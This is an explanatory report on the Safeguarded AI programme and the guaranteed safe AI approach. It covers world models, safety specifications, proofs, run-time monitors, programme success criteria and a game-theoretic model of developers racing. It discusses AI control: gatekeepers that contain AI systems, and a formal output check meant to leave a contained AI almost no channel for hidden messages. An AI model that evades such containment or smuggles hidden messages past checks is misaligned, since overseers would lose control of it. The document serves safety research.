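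A world model can combine the two kinds of uncertainty, as the first tank's model did with the pump's switch and household demand. The proof must then show that the chance of an accident stays below a limit even under the worst possible demand, so the guarantee does not depend on guessed probabilities.

### A correct proof and an overflowing tank

A second water tank, which must always contain between 4 and 10 units, shows how the parts work together. At each step, households remove between 1 and 3 units, and nobody knows the probability of each amount. The controller adds 4 units if the level is 7 or less, and otherwise adds nothing.

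There are two cases to check, starting from any level between 4 and 10.

- If the level is between 4 and 7, the controller adds 4 units and households remove between 1 and 3. The level therefore rises by between 1 and 3 units. The lowest possible result is 4 + 1 = 5, and the highest is 7 + 3 = 10.
- If the level is above 7 and at most 10, the controller adds nothing. The level falls by between 1 and 3 units. The result is more than 7 − 3 = 4 and at most 10 − 1 = 9.

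In both cases the next level is between 4 and 10, so the same argument applies to every later step. If the tank's level starts in this range, it never leaves it. The range serves as the certificate, as the number 90 did for the first tank.

Now suppose everyone goes on holiday and demand falls to 0. If the level is 7, the controller adds 4 units and the level becomes 7 + 4 − 0 = 11, so the tank overflows. The proof contains no mistake, but the model no longer matches reality, as with the stronger pump on the first tank.

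A monitor that takes one reading per step would detect the missing demand only when the level had already reached 11. Monitors help most when there is time between the first departure from the model and the accident. Designers can create that time by leaving a margin, for example by aiming to keep the level below 8 in a tank that can hold 10.

They could also widen the model to cover the holiday by letting demand be anything from 0 to 3, but the owner would then have to replace the pump. At a level of 6.5, the old pump's 4 units could take the tank to 10.5, while adding nothing could leave it at 3.5, so no switching rule can avoid both dangers. A pump that adds 3 units works if it runs at levels from 4 to 7 and stays off above 7. When it runs, the next level is at least 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 and at most 7 + 3 − 0 = 10. When it is off, the tank loses at most 3 units, so the level stays between 4 and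 10.

### The general statement: *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

Other researchers also proposed this combination of model, specification and proof. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark found that their research plans were very similar. In May 2024, they and 13 others, including Ammann, set out the common approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

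Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by four mathematical objects. The policy π is the rule by which the system chooses actions. The world model m describes the possible results of each action. The specification ψ gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 under a given model, such as its probability of staying safe. The verifier V calculates or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result is in an acceptable range. In the tank example, π is the rule for the pump, m is the arithmetic of the water level, including the range of demand, ψ scores the policy on keeping the level between 4 and 10, and V is whoever works through the two cases.

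The definition also has three conditions. The specification should express the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. And the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible by overestimating what could go wrong. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a relevant effect that nobody thought of would violate it.

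The paper grades the many ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models, level 0 is having no model, level 1 is a simulator that nobody can read, level 2 is an AI-written model that researchers compare with published science, level 3 is a model that experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model that mathematicians have proved to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5, the guarantee holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple aimed for levels 2 to 4. Level 2 doesn't require experts to have audited the whole model, although he had earlier given human auditing as the reason for trusting it.

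The levels can differ within one system. Engineers might have a very rigorous model of a car's sensors and a much rougher one of pedestrians. The paper's other examples include translating computer code, screening DNA orders and stabilising the climate. The authors expected some of these uses soon, but others were very ambitious. The case for the approach is much stronger for code than for the climate.

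Dalrymple and colleagues also considered doing without a separate world model. Researchers might instead extract a readable policy from a trained AI system and prove directly that it is safe. This could be harder than modelling the world. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, but nobody can write down all that a grandmaster knows. However, the rules of a hospital or an economy are not written down either, and the authors accept that only experience will show which route is easier in a given field. They recommend continuing with tests in the meantime, as part of a portfolio of approaches.

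### Can a world model ever be complete enough?

The most common objection is that no model of the real world will be good enough to support a guarantee. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would have reduced a 50% risk only to about 40%.

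Dalrymple accepts that proofs about machines need physical assumptions. He told TNW that an earlier DARPA project used formal verification to protect a small drone from hackers, but that the proof could rule out weaknesses only by assuming limits on what an attacker could physically do to the drone. He and Dickson disagree about whether people can make such assumptions reliable enough in more complicated settings.

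Dickson's hardest example is a new virus. He argues that the only precise way to predict its effect on people is to simulate an entire human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a model that errs on the safe side, not an exact prediction. For example, researchers could show that a virus cannot infect people without knowing how ill it would make anyone. They could check every pair of viral and human cell-surface proteins for one that could let the virus in. This would require modelling only a tiny patch of cell surface at a time. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which must enter cells to work.

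Her example shows how much smaller a cautious model can be than a complete one, but it does not show that biologists can yet predict those protein interactions well enough for a proof. A cautious model is also safe only if it includes every important route to harm, and her example covers just one. Dickson mentions another, which is using gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell.

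Ammann also describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but treating it as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. This is good evidence that a simple model can be useful, but nobody had proved a limit on this model's errors, so it could not have supported a safety guarantee by itself.

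Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, makes the same objection more briefly in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time thinking directly about what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge a written assumption, though writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

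The paper also answers that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula shows how accurate the model must be, but someone still has to establish ε, which the critics think nobody can know.

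Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably. They reason that if such planning is possible, then so are accurate enough models of the world. This is a persuasive argument that such models are possible in principle. But the AI system's knowledge might be in a form that no person can read, and they accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade readability for accuracy. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen.

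Ammann's reply did not satisfy Hatfield-Dodds, who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This objection overlooks that the guarantee always depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. The second tank supports a narrower criticism, that the monitor may be too late.

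He also complained that supporters have well-understood, closed settings in mind when they call the approach feasible, but call it important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Ammann does limit the approach to well-understood subjects that are not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, and she does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. She argues that many narrow applications could still protect society from dangerous AI by securing critical infrastructure. Ammann had also said that the approach was meant to contain, among other systems, AI able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone could write a cautious model of that psychology. For such systems, she proposes to allow only outputs that pass a formal check. When a task has a provably unique correct answer, for example, the AI system can only give that answer or decline, which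 leaves it almost no way to pass on a hidden message. That could work for a mathematical problem or a power station's schedule, but not for open conversation.

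## What the 2024 thesis said must hold, and what would count as success

Dalrymple organised the 2024 programme around three claims a sceptic might make about AI with safety guarantees: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system could not compete economically, and that nobody would adopt one. Each technical area had to refute one of these claims with a demonstration.

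### Three claims and three demonstrations

#### Nobody can specify safety in the real world

Work in the Scaffolding area had to show that people can write a formal safety specification for a real system. Dalrymple planned a tool for experts who are not mathematicians, such as grid engineers and epidemiologists. They would use it to write, refine and connect models and specifications of the systems they work on.

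If grid engineers used this tool to write a specification, and other engineers could find no dangerous situation that the specification allowed, the claim would be hard to maintain for power grids. It could still be true elsewhere, including for Dickson's hardest example, a new virus.

The specifications would also have to be good, unlike the overflow rule that allowed a controller never to run the pump. Dalrymple wanted the tool to help people attack and repair specifications, but he did not make surviving such attacks a condition of success.

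#### A provably safe system could not compete

The Machine Learning area had to show that, given a good specification, it is worthwhile to train an AI system that provably satisfies it. The demonstration had to be a learned controller for a complex and important system, running in simulation, with proved limits on the probability of harm. The controller also had to perform better than controllers without certificates and cope better with adverse events. In the April 2025 call for proposals, Dalrymple gave as an example of the competition "LLM agent loops", which are programs that repeatedly ask a large language model what to do next and then do it.

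This is a demanding test because developers can use only controllers that the verifier can approve, and the best possible controller may not be among them. A certified controller can still beat the existing alternatives. For example, a grid operator who distrusts a controller may pay to keep extra power stations on standby, and a proof might justify keeping fewer.

Success would be good evidence that a guarantee need not ruin performance. It would provide less evidence about how much the method requires, including the experts' time, computing power for the proof search and a new proof whenever the grid changes. Dalrymple set no limit on any of these. A simulation also cannot reveal an error that it shares with the world model, so the result would be more convincing if a separate team had built the simulator. ARIA cancelled the Machine Learning area before anyone attempted the demonstration.

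#### Nobody would adopt one

The remaining claim is that the economy would adopt only mainstream AI even if provably safe systems existed. In the thesis, Dalrymple wanted the Applications area to overcome the barriers to adoption in a valuable field, so that at least one organisation would use a safeguarded system in its regular work.

If one such organisation used the technology, that would disprove the claim that nobody would, but it would not show that the economy as a whole would choose it over mainstream AI, especially if the organisation had a grant from ARIA. Better evidence would be that the organisation kept paying for the system after the grant ended, or that a competitor bought one too.

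Dalrymple changed the sceptic's claim in the Applications call of August 2024. The new claim was that guaranteed safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI. The main aim was to improve on existing operations, and regular use by an operator became a stretch goal for 2028. Achieving the main aim would not quite refute the new claim, because mainstream AI might improve those operations more.

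Comparing a safeguarded system with existing operations makes sense where worries about reliability keep people from using mainstream AI, because existing operations are then the real alternative. Dalrymple looked for such application areas. But if mainstream AI became reliable enough for them, a safeguarded system would have to compete with it directly.

### Degrees of success

Dalrymple described success as a ladder:

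1. Any one of the three demonstrations would make the programme "valuable".
2. All three together would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".
3. By its end, the programme would have a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain. An AI system would improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness, in a setting where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds.
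4. Scientists would then agree that AI with quantitative safety guarantees is a viable direction for research and development.

The lowest step requires only a modelling tool, even if no AI system ever runs behind a gatekeeper. Dalrymple thought such a tool could be useful in climate modelling, engineering design, insurance and macroeconomics. At best, he hoped it would have an impact like that of the relational model, the 1970 proposal by the computer scientist Edgar Codd that led to the database language SQL. That would be a major achievement, but it would not by itself make advanced AI safer.

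The Applications demonstration would be the most informative of the three, because a deployed gatekeeper needs both a specification and a certified controller. If it succeeded, it would largely refute all three claims for that one use.

The proof of concept is in one way easier than the set of demonstrations below it on the ladder, because it could be a decision-support tool that advises a person who then decides, and no organisation would have to adopt it permanently. But it is harder in another way, because it must improve both performance and robustness. A grid controller that cut costs by 3% in normal weather but allowed more blackouts during storms would fail.

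The step from a proof of concept to a consensus is the least secure. Dalrymple wrote that the demonstration "would in turn produce" the consensus, but scientists could accept the result and still doubt that the method would work in harder domains. The consensus he wanted also required scientists to agree that the method could make superhuman AI agents safe to use within 15 years, and that it could meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Both figures come from his argument about competition between AI developers. A better controller for one power grid would be weak evidence for either claim.

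### Choosing an application area

Dalrymple listed seven criteria that a suitable area for an early demonstration would probably meet. The table applies them to grid balancing, one of his candidates, and to predicting crime in order to plan police patrols. He had mentioned crime as a subject where a model can contain bias that is hard to notice.

| Criterion | Balancing a power grid | Planning police patrols |
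|---|---|---|
| (a) Scalability: the problem comes in many sizes | Passes: from one generator and one town to a whole country | Passes: from one street to a whole city |
| (b) Known in principle: scientists broadly understand the subject and can measure it | Passes: engineers understand the physics and have good instruments | Fails: experts disagree about causes, and victims do not report every crime |
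| (c) Predictable in principle: tiny differences at the start do not swamp the forecast | Passes over short periods | Doubtful: one crime may depend on a chance meeting |
| (d) Need for high trust: unreliability keeps AI out | Passes: a blackout can endanger lives | Passes: errors can harm innocent people |
| (e) No bias, or a plan to deal with it | Passes for physical measurements | Fails without a plan: records partly reflect where police have looked |
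| (f) Large-scale relevance: benefits could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Passes | Possibly passes |
| (g) Existing baseline: someone already does the job | Passes: operators already forecast demand and schedule power stations | Passes: police already plan patrols |

For (a), Dalrymple imagined five sizes of problem. The smallest is almost trivial, and the second is difficult but solvable with mathematics on paper. Existing methods routinely solve the third but have difficulty with the fourth, and a practical solution to the largest would be a "game-changer". Working through the series would show a team how far its method can go, even if it fails at the largest size.

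Criteria (b) and (c) separate the difficulty of proving safety from the difficulty of the underlying science. If a team failed to prove a grid controller safe, nobody could blame a lack of basic knowledge about electricity. But the same criteria exclude the subjects where critics most doubt that a good world model is possible. Success in an area that met them would therefore provide little evidence that such a model is possible for epidemics caused by unfamiliar viruses, or for human behaviour.

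Some of Dalrymple's candidate areas fit these criteria poorly. He included weather prediction, although weather is the standard example of a system in which tiny differences grow until they spoil the forecast. Forecasts for the next few days could still pass (c). He also included planning for research and development, but there is no generally accepted model of how research leads to discoveries. The candidates were only areas he was exploring, so including one did not mean it had passed.

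In the August 2024 call, Dalrymple excluded verified software (programs proved correct). He considered it highly suitable for a simple form of gatekeeper, because the specification already contains the world model. But AI researchers already thought verified software was possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change people's minds about what is possible. Excluding it made the demonstration more original but harder, since every team would have to model something physical. Ammann reversed this decision in 2026 when she began with cybersecurity.

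### Two ways to state the same value

The thesis has two financial thresholds. Criterion (f) requires possible benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the proof of concept needs a setting where full deployment has a net present value of billions. Net present value is what future benefits are worth today, minus costs. Later benefits count for less because money available now can earn interest.

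Suppose an application brings benefits of £300m a year for ever, after costs, and the discount rate is 5%. The first payment arrives in a year and is worth £300m ÷ 1.05, or about £286m, today. Adding up all the payments gives, in millions of pounds:

300/1.05 + 300/1.05² + 300/1.05³ + … = 300/0.05 = 6,000

The application is therefore worth £6bn. At 5.33%, the rate Dalrymple used elsewhere in the thesis, it would be worth about £5.6bn. The two thresholds are roughly equivalent if the benefits last indefinitely. If the benefits stopped after ten years because a better technology replaced the system, the total at 5% would be only about £2.3bn.

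In the August 2024 call, Dalrymple replaced the annual figure in (f) with a total value of billions, so the same threshold then applied to choosing an area and to the final demonstration. Ammann went back to an annual figure of hundreds of millions in the 2026 thesis.

Both thresholds describe what an area could be worth if the technology spread through it, not what a demonstration earns. They also include value that mainstream AI could provide without guarantees. If mainstream AI could provide £250m of the £300m a year, the guarantees would add £50m a year, worth £1bn in total. That smaller figure is the relevant one for judging the claim that guaranteed safe AI adds no economic value.

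### Could anyone tell whether the programme had succeeded?

An outsider can judge a target most easily if it specifies a number, a date, a baseline and who decides whether the team has met it. The table combines the thesis with the 2024 and 2025 calls for proposals, which supplied many of the details missing from the thesis.

| Target | Number | Date | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: experts can use the tool | None for users | Language by September 2026, software by September 2027 | None | Other funded teams |
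| Machine Learning: a certified controller beats uncertified ones | Applicants propose their own | End of 2027 | Uncertified AI and off-the-shelf tools | Applications teams |
| Applications: an organisation uses the system | One organisation | Products or pilots by the end of 2027, regular use by 2028 as a stretch goal | Existing operations | None named |
| All three: a viable path | Three demonstrations | End of the programme | None | None named |
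| Proof of concept | One domain, worth billions | End of the programme | Existing operations | None named |
| Scientific consensus | Under 15 years, over 5% of value | None | A rough estimate of present opinion | None named |

The baselines are the best part of the design. In the Applications area, ARIA planned to fund some potential customers, and Dalrymple wanted them to help establish how well current operations perform. In Machine Learning, he asked applicants to choose a metric for each technical objective and first measure what existing tools could do. They also had to forecast how the results would change over two years, taking account of general progress in AI. That would help to distinguish the programme's effects from improvements that would have happened without it.

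The numerical criteria are much weaker. Dalrymple did not say how large an improvement on existing operations had to be, so a saving of 0.1% might count. He also set no general limit on the probability of harm, for the good reason that he wanted the people affected by each application to choose it.

The Theory part of Scaffolding also has few numerical targets. Dalrymple funded it first because most of the thesis depended on its progress, and he said figures of merit would not drive it. Each team would propose its own criteria, such as proving three properties of a mathematical construction. He asked that some criteria be precise enough for a computer to check in principle. He did put a few numbers in his wish list for the language, which was to handle a neural network with 100 million parameters and check at least two kinds of proof certificate.

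Dalrymple planned to survey the programme's researchers confidentially twice a year, because a team can prove exactly what it promised and still produce something that nobody needs. The survey would help show whether teams were using each other's results, how well they collaborated and whether people outside the programme were excited about their work.

Colleagues would also judge other parts of the programme. Dalrymple planned to assess the software behind the platform against requirements from the Theory and Machine Learning teams, and the user interfaces through reviews by teams across the programme. After 12 months he would decide whether to continue each project. Users are good judges of whether a tool works, but these users all received money from the same programme. Many were also mathematicians, while the demonstration called for a tool that other people could use. It would be fairer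 to give the tool to grid engineers with no connection to ARIA and count how many produced a model that passed an independent review.

The schedule in the April 2025 call left little room for delay. Dalrymple would choose two to four application areas in July 2026, two months before the Theory teams finished defining the language. Other teams would complete the software in August or September 2027. Applications teams would have prototypes earlier, but they would have only about four months with the finished software before their products or pilots were due at the end of that year.

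Consensus is the hardest target to judge. Researchers could have measured it by asking AI experts, at the start and end of the programme, how long the approach would take and how much value it would bring. Dalrymple gave his own rough estimate of opinion at the time but did not propose a survey.

### Beliefs the demonstrations would not test

The plan also depended on several beliefs that none of the three demonstrations was designed to test. If any of these beliefs was false, the programme could fail even if the mathematics worked.

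The Machine Learning team needed a frontier model that it could copy and retrain. In June 2025 Dalrymple described a secure facility that would keep the AI contained. Ordinary access through a company's website would not allow this, because the model would still run on the company's computers. The team would need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or very close cooperation from the owner. But Dalrymple excluded for-profit companies from the grant because he doubted that they could meet his standards of governance and security. An AI company could take part only by creating a separate UK non-profit.

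Dalrymple also needed enough talented people in the UK, and he listed whether he could find them among the questions he was still trying to answer. The organisation had to be in the UK, and foreign applicants had to be ready to move there. The funding call would test whether there were enough such people, and Dalrymple reserved the right to fund nobody if no team was good enough.

Dalrymple also believed that the Machine Learning work could remain secret. He expected success to reduce accidents but also to make AI easier to misuse, because a method for training a system to satisfy any specification would also work for a harmful one. He therefore wanted to prevent leaks of the models and even of most specific ideas for algorithms. This secrecy made a scientific consensus harder to reach, because outside scientists could not repeat the training.

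Proof certificates would partly solve that problem, because outsiders could check them without repeating the training. Dalrymple also mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a claim is true without learning anything else. These take a lot of computation, though the amount is falling. Either method could show that a controller met its specification, but not how much work it had taken to train, which scientists would need to know before agreeing that the approach was practical.

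The plan's last untested assumption was that dangerous AI might not become openly available. If anyone can download a dangerous model or use it through an ordinary chat service, a gatekeeper cannot protect society from that model, because it protects only the users who choose to go through it. The 2024 thesis does not state this assumption explicitly. ARIA named it in 2026, when it said that faster progress in AI had proved the assumption false.

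### Why each area had different intellectual property rules

These beliefs help to explain why Dalrymple gave each technical area different rules about who could own and publish its results.

Teams working on Scaffolding had to publish their papers and release their code under licences that let anyone reuse it. They could hold a patent only if they promised not to use it against others. Dalrymple wanted this openness partly to help ideas spread, and partly because he imagined rival companies and countries eventually using the platform to check certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm that everyone was keeping to international rules. A mixture of private rights would complicate this, and people would have less reason to trust a checker they could not inspect. In 2025 Dalrymple specified that users could choose between two standard open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.

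The Machine Learning work had to be secret, for the reasons above. The organisation could apply for patents, but Dalrymple expected it to keep most inventions as trade secrets, because a patent makes an invention public. A board would decide what to release, and its only duty would be to ensure that the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. By June 2025 Dalrymple still required the work to be done securely but had no fixed rule on ownership. Applicants had to propose one and explain how they would stop the inventions from passing to a company with other aims.

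Teams working on applications would own the models and control systems they built, as is ordinary commercial practice. This suited the aim of adoption, because a company is more likely to invest in a product that competitors cannot simply copy. Dalrymple asked only for permission to use the teams' data in non-commercial research elsewhere in the programme.

The rules for Scaffolding and Applications would make sense whether or not dangerous AI became openly available. The case for secrecy in Machine Learning depended much more on the belief that it would not. Once anyone could obtain models with similar abilities, hiding the programme's methods would prevent less misuse but still make it harder for outsiders to examine the work.

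## The strategic argument: why rival developers might choose the safe path

A developer may agree that safety guarantees work and still avoid them, for fear that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Dalrymple wanted a scientific consensus that, he argued, would make it rational for competitors to choose safety together. He called this his "most aspirational theory of change".

Developers on the safe path would use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Scientists would have to agree that such systems could eventually protect humanity from rogue AI, that the path would take less than 15 years, and that it would meanwhile yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value. He claimed that there would then be a "new, cooperative Nash equilibrium" in which rivals could agree to take the safe path.

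The claim rests on a small game-theoretic model in Appendix B of the thesis. Dalrymple gives the model's inputs and results but omits most of the steps between them. Working through those steps shows which inputs matter and how much rivals would have to trust each other.

### Dilemmas and stag hunts

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose two developers each choose between a safe design with guarantees and a mainstream design without them. They might be playing one of three kinds of game.

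In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better with the mainstream design whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both chose safety. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the mainstream design. Each has little reason to trust the other's promise to be safe, because a developer gains by breaking its promise.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a hare if the other won't. The game between developers likewise has two equilibria, one in which both choose safety and one in which both choose mainstream. Both developers prefer the safe equilibrium, and neither gains by leaving it, but each must trust the other to choose it too.

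In a deadlock, both developers prefer racing to a joint safety agreement, even if neither would break it, so they have nothing to negotiate.

Researchers disagree about which of these games describes AI development. According to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that any extra burden from responsible development puts well-meaning developers in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In Dalrymple's model, AI development can be any of the three games. Safety always adds a burden, but a developer who avoids that burden also risks being caught in the accident, and a large enough risk outweighs the advantage gained.

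### The inputs and the four payoffs

The model has two identical players who choose once, and one of them wins the race. Dalrymple measures every outcome on a scale from 0, for an accident, to 1, for winning with mainstream AI and no accident. He used these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with a safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident with a mainstream design | 50% |
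| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | 5% |
| Chance of winning when both make the same choice | 50% |
| Value left to the loser if a mainstream player wins, compared with the winner's | 10% |
| Value left to the loser if a safe player wins, compared with the winner's | at least 99% |
| Annual discount rate | 5.33% |

The next step is to work out what the safe path is worth. Let T be the number of years for which developers must keep AI inside guaranteed systems, and let α₀ be the fraction of unconstrained AI's value that they can still obtain in those years. After T years they obtain all of it. With a discount rate of 5.33%, £1 next year is worth γ = 1/1.0533 of £1 today, so £1 in t years is worth γᵗ. If unconstrained AI would bring the same benefit every year, the first T years account for a share 1 − γᵀ of its total present value, and all later years account for γᵀ. The fraction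 of the total that a safe developer keeps is therefore

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumed T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%. Since γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, the first decade accounts for 40.5% of the total value. The safe developer keeps 16.9% of the first decade's value and all of the value after that, so α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.663.

(The thesis also gives α₀ as 16.6% in the caption to a chart, and the text version of another chart puts it at 20%. The three figures give values of α between 0.66 and 0.68, so the discrepancy has little effect.)

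The payoffs follow by averaging over who wins and whether there is an accident.

- If both players choose safety, each wins half the time, and the loser keeps 99% of the winner's value. The payoff is 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.663) = 0.656.
- If you choose safety and your rival chooses mainstream, you win 5% of the time. Otherwise your rival wins, and you get a tenth of the value if there is no accident. The payoff is 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.080.
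- If you choose mainstream and your rival chooses safety, you win 95% of the time and avoid an accident in half of those cases. The payoff is 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 = 0.508.
- If both choose mainstream, the payoff is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275.

After rounding, these are the four values in the thesis:

| Your payoff | Rival chooses safety | Rival chooses mainstream |
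|---|---|---|
| You choose safety | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A developer does better to be safe if its rival is safe (a payoff of 0.66 rather than 0.51), and to race if its rival races (0.28 rather than 0.08). The game is therefore a stag hunt. A successful programme would make it an equilibrium for both developers to be safe, but both racing would remain an equilibrium too.

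### How far each player must trust the other

The same four numbers show how much trust an agreement needs, although Dalrymple does not calculate this. Let q be your probability that your rival will choose safety. Choosing safety gains you 0.656 − 0.508 = 0.148 if you are right about your rival, and loses you 0.275 − 0.080 = 0.195 if you are wrong. Safety is the better choice only if

0.148q > 0.195(1 − q),

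which means that q must be above about 57%.

A player who has no idea what the rival will do, and so treats the two choices as equally likely, would therefore race. α would have to rise to about 0.71 for that player to choose safety. With α₀ at 16.9%, that means shortening the restricted period from ten years to about eight. So even on Dalrymple's optimistic assumptions about the technology, an agreement would need other support, such as inspections or a history of kept promises.

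### Why the deadline matters most

With the other inputs fixed, joint safety is an equilibrium only if α is above about 0.505. If the safe path yields 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way, α stays above that threshold if the path takes no more than about 14 years. The limits in the thesis are under 15 years and over 5%. A path at exactly 15 years and 5% would fall just below the threshold, because a 15-year path would need to yield about 8.6%. The discrepancy is small, but a path can meet both limits without making joint safety an equilibrium.

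The interim benefits matter much less than the deadline. With no interim benefits, a ten-year path gives α = 0.595, which is enough for an equilibrium, as is any path of up to about 13 years. Raising the benefits to 5% extends that limit by only one year. The deadline stops mattering only if developers can obtain more than half the value of unconstrained AI while the restrictions last.

In July 2026, Dalrymple estimated on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Alignment with Awakening* that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that a contained superintelligence could do safely, because people could specify each one tightly enough that it has a unique solution. A share of today's GDP is not the same as a share of the value of future AI, but if α₀ were in that range, the longest acceptable path would be 14 to 16 years.

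A chart in the thesis shows how the programme was supposed to change the game. Dalrymple put current perceptions at 30 years and 3%. At those values, joint safety is worth about 0.23, less than the 0.275 from joint racing, so the game is a deadlock. After a successful programme, people would expect 13 years and 6%, while the actual figures would be 10 years and 20%. The programme therefore needed convincing demonstrations, whose main strategic effect would be to shorten the time developers expected the safe path to take.

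The expected perceptions of 13 years and 6% are only just inside the safe zone. Joint safety would be worth 0.533 and betraying a safe rival 0.502, so a player would gain little by cooperating and lose a lot if the rival betrayed them. Each player would have to be about 87% sure that the other will choose safety. The 57% figure applies only once both players have recognised the better reality.

### How dangerous mainstream AI must be

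If your rival is safe, switching to mainstream AI changes the outcome only when it makes you the winner. In that case, you give up a nearly certain α for the chance that mainstream AI causes no accident, which Dalrymple put at 50%. Joint safety is therefore stable roughly when α is greater than that chance, so the threshold for α is close to one half.

With α at 0.663 and only the accident risk of mainstream AI changing, the game takes three forms:

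| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Game |
|---|---|
| Below about 34% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| About 34% to 93% | Stag hunt |
| Above about 93% | Safety is always the better choice |

Dalrymple's figure of 50% is within the range for a stag hunt, but he called it "minimally confident" and did not derive it from evidence about AI. If the true probability of disaster could be anything from 0% to 100%, a guess of 50% minimises the largest possible error. The same reasoning gives 50% for any event with two outcomes, including an aircraft crashing on its next flight. That is reasonable under complete ignorance, but a developer with any evidence would use a different number, and the game may then no longer be a stag hunt.

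*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, contains a similar model in which developers choose between building superintelligence and pausing. The risk of doom at which the game becomes a stag hunt depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is, both measured relative to pausing. This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

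With Dalrymple's numbers, a winner gains 1 − 0.66 = 0.34 compared with the safe path and a victim of an accident loses 0.66, so an accident is only about twice as bad as winning is good. The ratio is this low because he measures value in money, which means an accident can destroy only the future benefits of AI. Someone who cares about human survival for other reasons would accept the safe path at a much lower risk of an accident. The post cites public estimates of at least 10% from Elon Musk and from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. At 10%, Dalrymple's inputs give a prisoner's dilemma, but a player who thought an accident more than nine times as bad as winning is good would be in a stag hunt.

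Patience has a similar effect. Dalrymple took his discount rate of 5.33% from the overnight lending rate between American banks, which includes compensation for inflation. For one chart he instead used 1%, a rate meant for the distant future. At that rate the threshold for a stag hunt falls from 34% to about 9%, because a patient player loses very little from a ten-year delay. Government ministers who think in decades might therefore cooperate in situations where investors would race.

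By contrast, the accident risk of the safe design could rise from 0.6% to about 24%, and joint safety would still be an equilibrium. The argument does not depend on nearly perfect proofs, but both players must believe that the safe design is much safer than the alternative.

### The winner has to share

Dalrymple assumed that a safe winner would leave the loser at least 99% as well off as the winner, because safe designs would serve many countries' interests. The equilibrium depends heavily on this assumption. If a safe winner left the loser only 10% as well off, as a mainstream winner would, joint safety would be worth 0.36 and betraying a safe rival 0.48. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma even with a 50% risk of accidents. Joint safety is stable only if a safe winner leaves the loser at least about half as well off as the winner.

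*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models a race in which a careful winner has no duty to share. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

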